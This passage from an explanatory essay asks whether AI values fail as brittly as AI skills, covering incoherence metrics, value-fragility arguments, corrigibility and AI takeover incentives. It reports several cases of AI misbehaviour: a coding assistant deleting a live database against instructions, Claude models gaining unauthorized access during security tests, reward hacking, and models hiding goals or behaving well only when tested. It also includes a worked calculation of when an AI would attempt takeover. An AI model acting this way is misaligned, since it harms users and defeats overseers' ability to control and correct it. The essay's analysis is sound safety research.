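Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these networks learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably. But every training example came from a program heading for the right target, so the networks had no wrong target to learn by mistake.

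Averaging several answers also reduces inconsistency. With o4-mini, it divided the variance by the number of answers averaged, as expected in theory. For a model with squared bias of 0.10 and variance of 0.10, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.20. An agent can't average several attempts at an action like deleting a file.

### A better model can get a worse score

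Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent, as in this invented example.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The larger model has less of both kinds of error. Its score is higher only because its steady errors have almost disappeared.

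For coding tasks, error-incoherence on a given test equals the model's pass rate. If a model's code passes the test in a share p of attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the pass rate rises from 10% to 90%.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. Under the original code, a model that gives the right answer in eight attempts out of nine scored 1.000, the highest possible error-incoherence. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that splits its answers equally between three options scored 0.940. The first score is correct by definition, because that model's rare mistake isn't its usual answer. But few people would call a model that is usually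 right more of a hot mess than one that guesses.

They then reanalysed the raw data from Hägele and colleagues for Qwen3 and two other model families, using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. Larger models therefore contradicted themselves less, so the claim that they are more of a hot mess doesn't hold for these families.

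The finding about reasoning length holds up better against this criticism. Models are less accurate on questions that take more reasoning, and lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose as reasoning got longer.

After criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. A co-author of the paper agreed online that the word "coherence" had caused confusion.

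### Accidents or a rival goal?

If an AI system's values are brittle, it matters a great deal whether they fail in the same way each time. Consistent failures act like a rival goal that every copy of the system shares, whereas random ones lead to something like industrial accidents. Suppose 10,000 copies of an assistant each process one invoice and get it wrong by $100. If the direction of each error is random, the errors mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about $10,000. If every error favours the same supplier, it gains $1 million.

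Accidents can still do terrible harm that no later error cancels out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Commenting on RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, David Johnston connected error-incoherence to Soares's claim that ability generalizes further than good values. If Soares is right, a very capable agent with a wrong goal knows how to achieve it, so its failures should be consistent. An agent that picked a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work, so it would not be very capable. Mostly random failures in powerful models would therefore be evidence against Soares. Johnston considered the existing results extremely weak evidence, but liked that someone had found a way to study the question.

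Another commenter replied that a capable agent may randomise on purpose, as a good poker player does when bluffing. This makes the measure harder to apply to agents that compete with others, but doesn't affect questions with one right answer.

Hägele and colleagues still take wrong goals seriously. They divide bias further into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. Greater ability should shrink the first gap but can't shrink the second. If raters reward flattery, a more capable model will flatter them more reliably. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training objectives and on reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

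### Does a steady wrong answer reveal a wrong goal?

RobertM's strongest objection is that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry. KataGo consistently misjudged large rings, even though it was pursuing the right goal of winning. The agent that ran past the coin also failed consistently, but because it was pursuing the wrong goal. Both kinds of failure produce high bias, so high bias doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or has a wrong goal.

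Most of the tasks in the study measured ability. Only the safety questions concerned values, and they measured what models said they would do rather than their actual behavior. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, but the researchers picked that example because it was among the most variable. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but they couldn't measure bias because they had no right answer for comparison.

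Inconsistent behaviour can also come from a failure of skill. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* (2026) suggests two tests for an agent that does something harmful during a long task:

1. Repeat the relevant safety information just before the harmful decision. If the agent now behaves well, it had lost track of that information.
2. Give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. If it asks and then behaves well, it had failed to look for a danger it could have understood.

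If the agent still does harm after both, its values are the likely cause. The post predicts that few failures will remain at that stage, and that lost information explains most of the rise in inconsistency on long tasks. If so, many agent failures that look like brittle values are caused by brittle memory. Nobody seems to have run the tests on these data.

RobertM also worried about a model that hides a wrong goal during testing. A co-author replied that such a model would count as biased, because it consistently works towards an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on the goal, but if it behaves well throughout the tests, they will detect no bias, and its unintended mistakes could make it look like a harmless hot mess.

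*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a related problem for organisations that use AI. After a series of updates, a model's outputs could drift away from reality while staying consistent with one another and passing the usual checks. This drift would show up as bias if the right answers were known, but for much real work they aren't. Kinne founded a company that sells a method for detecting such drift, though the argument doesn't depend on the product.

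### Rare failures that happen every time

Even an accurate measure of bias and variance may misrepresent the danger, because it doesn't weight errors by how much harm they do. An agent might make harmless random slips in 5% of its tasks, but always switch off its monitoring software in one situation that comes up once in 100,000 tasks. That failure would make up only 0.02% of its errors, so fixing it would hardly change the agent's error-incoherence.

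RobertM asked why anyone should be reassured by a model whose bias is a thousand times smaller than its variance. An author answered that such a model's bad behaviour would be less likely to serve a single goal across copies or over time. That answer is reasonable if the tests cover the situations that matter. The agent in the example shows how an average can hide what happens in a situation the tests rarely include.

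Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that averaging would hide the difference between an agent that is always safe and one that is safe 99% of the time but catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

### What about newer models?

Nobody seems to have published the original bias and variance measurements for the models of late 2026, but other studies have measured consistency. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model scores 0.60 whether it succeeds or fails eight times out of nine, so this measure avoids the problem that Graham and colleagues found.

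*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 difficult programming tasks, running each model five times per task. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7% with partial credit, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. That count doesn't distinguish inconsistency from consistent failure, since a model could fall short in the same way every time.

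The best recent evidence on values comes from Graham and colleagues. They wrote 175 questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it's okay to return a lost wallet but keep the cash. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

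These models would therefore probably fail consistently if their values on such questions were wrong. But the questions were short and similar to what post-training covers, and the models answered with little or no reasoning. The result doesn't rule out inconsistency on long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found most of it.

Models with emergent misalignment were far less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was when asked 20 times. It had also lost 16 points on a maths test, so damaged skill may explain part of the inconsistency. Another version, fine-tuned on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, kept its maths score but still contradicted itself more than the original model. It often claimed to be Hitler when asked "Who are you?", and was just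 as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Fine-tuning had disrupted its values but not its maths, and the resulting values were too inconsistent to amount to a rival goal.

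## How robust do an AI's values need to be, and what follows for alignment work?

Premise 4 of the argument from brittle skills is that brittle values are dangerous. People disagree about how dangerous it would be for a model's values to fail in some unfamiliar situations. Some think almost any error in a very powerful AI's values would be fatal. Others think a moderately reliable AI would be safe enough, as long as people could still correct it.

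### Why might a small error in values ruin everything?

In his fragility-of-value argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a good future won't happen by default. Someone has to steer towards it, guided by a detailed set of human values, and leaving out even one of them could make the result nearly worthless. A strong optimizer won't leave things it doesn't value alone, because it could use their matter and energy for something it does value.

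Values can be slightly wrong in several ways, and some are much worse than others. Suppose the worth of a future is x × y, where x is the share of resources that goes to comfort and y is the share that goes to variety.

| What the AI maximizes | Share for comfort | True worth of the result |
|---|---|---|
| x × y (the correct values) | 50% | 0.250 |
| x × y^0.8 (variety counts for too little) | 56% | 0.247 |
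| x (variety is missing) | 100% | 0 |

Leaving variety out of an AI's values makes the result worthless, but giving it too little weight loses only about 1% of the best result. An AI could also value variety but have a distorted concept of it. If it counted random static as variety, and static was easy to make, it would produce static and the result would again be worth nothing. The fragility argument is therefore strong for missing or distorted values and weak for slightly wrong weights. KataGo's faulty count of liberties was a distorted concept, so a similar flaw in an AI's values could also make the result worthless.

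The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a newer version of the argument. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world such an AI would most want is basically worthless to people.
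3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and optimize hard for what it wants.

Conclusion: a superintelligence built with current methods would take over and create a worthless world.

The book adds that such an AI would never have enough matter and energy, because at least one of its many preferences would probably be open-ended.

Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but isn't sure of it, because models learn human concepts such as honesty early on, from human writing. He accepts much of the rest of the argument. He expects a nearly worthless world if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, unless it also gives real weight to something that is. His main objection is that developers don't need to build an AI that anyone would trust with that much power.

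### An assistant instead of a ruler

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI whose values are so good that people could safely let it run the future without correcting it. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies to this AI too, since power is useful for good goals as well as bad ones. It would take over and then do good things. Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions and don't take over.

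This goal is close to corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown. A corrigible AI could refuse to help with something abhorrent and still let its developers retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is a better near-term aim than a perfect sovereign, but they expect attempts to achieve it to fail.

For Carlsmith, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on four things: how much it wants the power, how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the actions involved, and how much it fears failing. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 10 points more to an AI than carrying on with its job. A failed attempt would cost it 5 points, and it dislikes the necessary actions by 2 points. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth

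10p − 5(1 − p) − 2

With a 20% chance of success, that comes to −4, so the AI carries on with its job. With a 99% chance, it comes to 7.85, so the AI attempts a takeover, even though its values haven't changed. Its dislike of the actions would have to be about five times as strong to stop it at 99%.

How robust an AI's values need to be therefore depends on what the AI can do. Carlsmith thinks the book assumes takeover has almost no downside for an AI, so any ambition is enough to motivate it. That might be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but he is mostly concerned with earlier systems that can help with alignment research and that people can still restrict.

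### Good enough to recognise a cat

Image classifiers are alien in the sense that invisible changes to a photo can fool them. Carlsmith notes that they are still reliable enough for many real uses, including on photos unlike those in their training data. He compares choosing a picture with a cat in it from a set of pictures to choosing an action that fits a common-sense reading of instructions from a set of possible actions. If the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, he sees no clear reason why it should generalize much worse on the second task than on the first.

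He applies the same idea to honesty. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI might still be honest in every situation where honesty matters for safety. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally may disagree about strange hypothetical cases, but that alone isn't a good reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where you would trust Sally.

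A pessimist who argues that an AI's alien values would be catastrophic has to show that those values fail on inputs the AI will really meet, and in ways that make it seek power. An AI that gets confused and answers a banker's question in rhyme has generalized badly, but it hasn't endangered anyone. Carlsmith thinks the book mostly shows that generalization will be imperfect, which isn't enough to establish catastrophe. He also thinks people who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat its good behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is easier.

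The comparison with classifiers is weaker when someone is choosing the inputs. KataGo was reliable against ordinary opponents, and its weakness in handling large rings of stones hardly mattered until people could create them on purpose. Some users of a public assistant also try to make it misbehave, so its real inputs will include attacks. Carlsmith also accepts that an AI that might destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than one that sorts photos.

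### Is corrigibility fragile too?

A slight flaw in a concept does more damage when an agent searches for whatever fits the concept best. Carlsmith hopes that corrigibility avoids this problem by working as a filter. An honest person usually rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action. They may also refuse to lie now even if this means they will tell five lies later, so they aren't minimizing their number of lies. An AI could rule out resisting shutdown in the same way.

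Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action might choose something odd without choosing to take over the world. Power helps with nearly any long-term goal, but it doesn't generally make an action more schmonest.

Carlsmith would like to see an argument that corrigibility is fragile, but he hasn't seen one yet. It would have to show that two slightly different sets of decision-making rules, which led to the same behaviour throughout training, would probably lead to very different behaviour later, with one AI staying safe and the other seeking power catastrophically. He thinks it would also have to explain why current models generalize as well as they do. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is confident of disaster. But a developer deciding whether to release a powerful system needs evidence that its corrigibility is robust, not just the lack of a good argument that it is fragile.

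His most important concession is about search. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and such an AI may search for ways around its own rules. If it won't lie, it may find a way to gain power without technically lying. Suppose its filter has a 99.9% chance of recognising each harmful route to its goal. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one route gets through is about 1% with 10 routes and 63% with 1,000. This is a version of the optimizer's curse. Alex Turner replies that an agent with roughly good values won't look for holes in them. That helps only if those values count against gaining power itself, as well as against particular methods of gaining it.

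Developers would also have to give the rules the right weight. An AI that gives honesty too little weight will lie when enough is at stake, but one that gives it too much may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is misleading, which would make it useless. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea.

Carlsmith hopes developers can make an AI more capable while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom, so that the system in use is the one they tested. A sudden jump in ability after the tests would be another problem, because the system could then differ from the tested one in ways nobody had checked. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be in unfamiliar situations constantly, because greater intelligence would give it so many new options. Carlsmith finds this plausible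 but not inevitable.

Deliberate deception would make tests of how an AI generalizes misleading. A capable AI might behave well in order to win its developers' trust, whereas an image classifier doesn't identify cats for that reason. Carlsmith is very worried about this, and says that an AI with alien long-term goals would have a motive to deceive.

He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, though he was speaking for himself. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, poorly understood drives in a superhuman AI. He wants earlier AIs to help researchers find a method that doesn't depend on such drives.

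### One failure in a million

If an assistant handles a billion inputs a day, a flaw that shows up once in a million inputs will appear about 1,000 times a day.

If each failure deletes a file and someone can restore it in half an hour, the repairs take 500 hours a day, roughly the work of 60 full-time employees. A large company could afford that. But if even one failure can't be undone, the average doesn't matter much. The next table shows how the risk depends on the share of irreversible failures.

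| Share of failures that are irreversible | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.37 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Ordinary testing can't establish rates this low. In the third row, an irreversible failure happens once in 10 trillion inputs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a developer would need about 30 trillion tests without such a failure. At a billion tests a day, that would take about 82 years. Making failures reversible is more practical, for instance by keeping backups or requiring a person's approval before the assistant does anything permanent.

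The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and spread evenly over time. Copies of the same model share its flaws, so a change in the world could suddenly make a rare input common for all of them. Even if a thousand reversible failures a day were manageable, a year's worth in one afternoon might not be.

A failure rate depends heavily on which situations are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's broadest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But an earlier search had found three of the four among roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in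 47,000.

The rate was higher still when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures cover different models and slightly different kinds of incident, so they aren't estimates of a single rate. But they show that averaging over hundreds of millions of mostly irrelevant transcripts can make a serious problem look negligible.

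The incidents aren't clear examples of bad values either. In the four earlier cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions could have done real harm because of a factual error. All these tests also ran without the security safeguards used with Anthropic's public models.

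### If skills and values break together

If skills and values are brittle for the same reasons, research on robustness is also research on alignment. A training method that finally protected a Go program against ring attacks might also help protect an assistant's honesty. Researchers could roughly gauge how robust a model's values are by measuring the least effort needed to attack one of its skills successfully.

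The gauge looks discouraging so far, since new attacks still beat all the Go defences and often fool even the best image classifiers. It's also unclear whether the gauge would measure values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model to care about animals and found no significant change in its common-sense reasoning or its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). This shows that a value can change a lot without affecting some of the tests developers already run. It doesn't refute the idea that brittleness is shared, because the experiment measured how strong the value was, not how well it withstood attack.

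A robustness test stops working if developers train models on the attacks it uses. Carlsmith recommends keeping some attacks out of training, so that developers can still use them to test how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### If values need their own tests and training

If errors in values are largely separate from errors in skill, developers have to measure and train values directly. They also have to repeat those measurements as models improve, because an agent may learn to correct its mistakes in skill without correcting its values.

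One difficulty is that training one value can change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and trained separate copies of four open models on individual values, using two training methods. They then tested every copy on a wide range of the other values, using scenarios in which two values conflicted.

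When training made a model act on a value more often, the score is the share of the remaining gap that closed, the same formula Domingues and colleagues applied to bad behaviour. When training made it act on a value less often, the score is negative, and its size is the share of the original rate that was lost. For example, if training a model to be kind lowers its rate of honest choices from 60% to 30%, its honesty score is −0.5.

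To predict the scores, Liu and colleagues used the models' internal activity. In one method, they gave a model answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, and recorded the average difference in activity. If two values produced similar differences, training on one tended to strengthen the other. Predictions based only on written descriptions of the values were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 with the real effects of training. The best methods using internal activity reached 0.45, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so a developer relying on them would still often be surprised.

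The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, although all the models were trained on large amounts of human writing, so their training data was similar.

Liu and colleagues also tested robustness by training a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model carried on in the same way. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the six values had similar internal patterns (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions made no significant difference. This suggests that developers can make values more robust by choosing ones that fit together, and can estimate the fit before training.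 However, the test covered one model with 8 billion weights and one kind of attack, and it didn't measure the model's skills.

Developers also need values to survive later training. The animal-compassion documents were used in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and assistant training, and much of their effect faded during ordinary assistant training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another model on question-and-answer examples about the same theme, and the table compares the two models' compassion scores.

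| Ordinary training examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents scored much higher at first, but after both models were trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, the difference was no longer significant. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the later training did more than erase the value. It may have taught the models to answer in a way that scores well on the test. The comparison was also uneven, because the document-trained model had learned from about 27 times as much text about compassion.

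Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents was more robust than training on questions and answers, but their results support this only for a short period of further training on one small model. The type of later training seems to matter too. In another of their experiments, training on example answers greatly reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning with an AI judge didn't. *Alignment Pretraining* had found that the effects of such documents survived later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training might explain why their results differ, since some of their models had been through assistant training before they were trained on the documents.

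The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project in which Claude worked on ten such failures in other models. The best methods Claude found also worked on a test it hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If this continues, fixing a known failure may become easy, and most of the difficulty will be in finding failures that no test covers yet.

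### If moderately robust values are enough

If Carlsmith is right, developers can accept some flaws in an AI's values, but they have to limit how hard it searches for options and make sure they can still correct it. They could give long-term goals only to the AIs that need them, and use AIs with short-term goals for jobs such as monitoring. They could also restrict what an AI can access, so that an attempt to seize power would probably fail.

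He also suggests checking a random sample of an AI's real work and using it for further training. If the AI can't tell which tasks are in the sample, it can't behave well only when someone is checking. In the earlier example, reviewing 1% of inputs would catch about ten of the thousand daily failures, provided the reviewers recognised them. That is plenty for finding and fixing a common, reversible flaw, but it offers little protection against a failure that would be disastrous even once.

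Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is closer to what "brittle values" means. Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. It argues only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

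METR assessed this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

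If METR is right, the things models still can't do currently provide some protection. Making models' skills more robust would weaken that protection, even if their values stayed the same. A developer might see fewer silly mistakes and feel reassured while flaws in the model's values were becoming more dangerous.

This protection may not last long. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI systems automating AI research was low for the July models, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. That is a problem for any plan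 that matches an AI's freedom to its abilities, because developers have to know what a model can do before they can decide how robust its values need to be.
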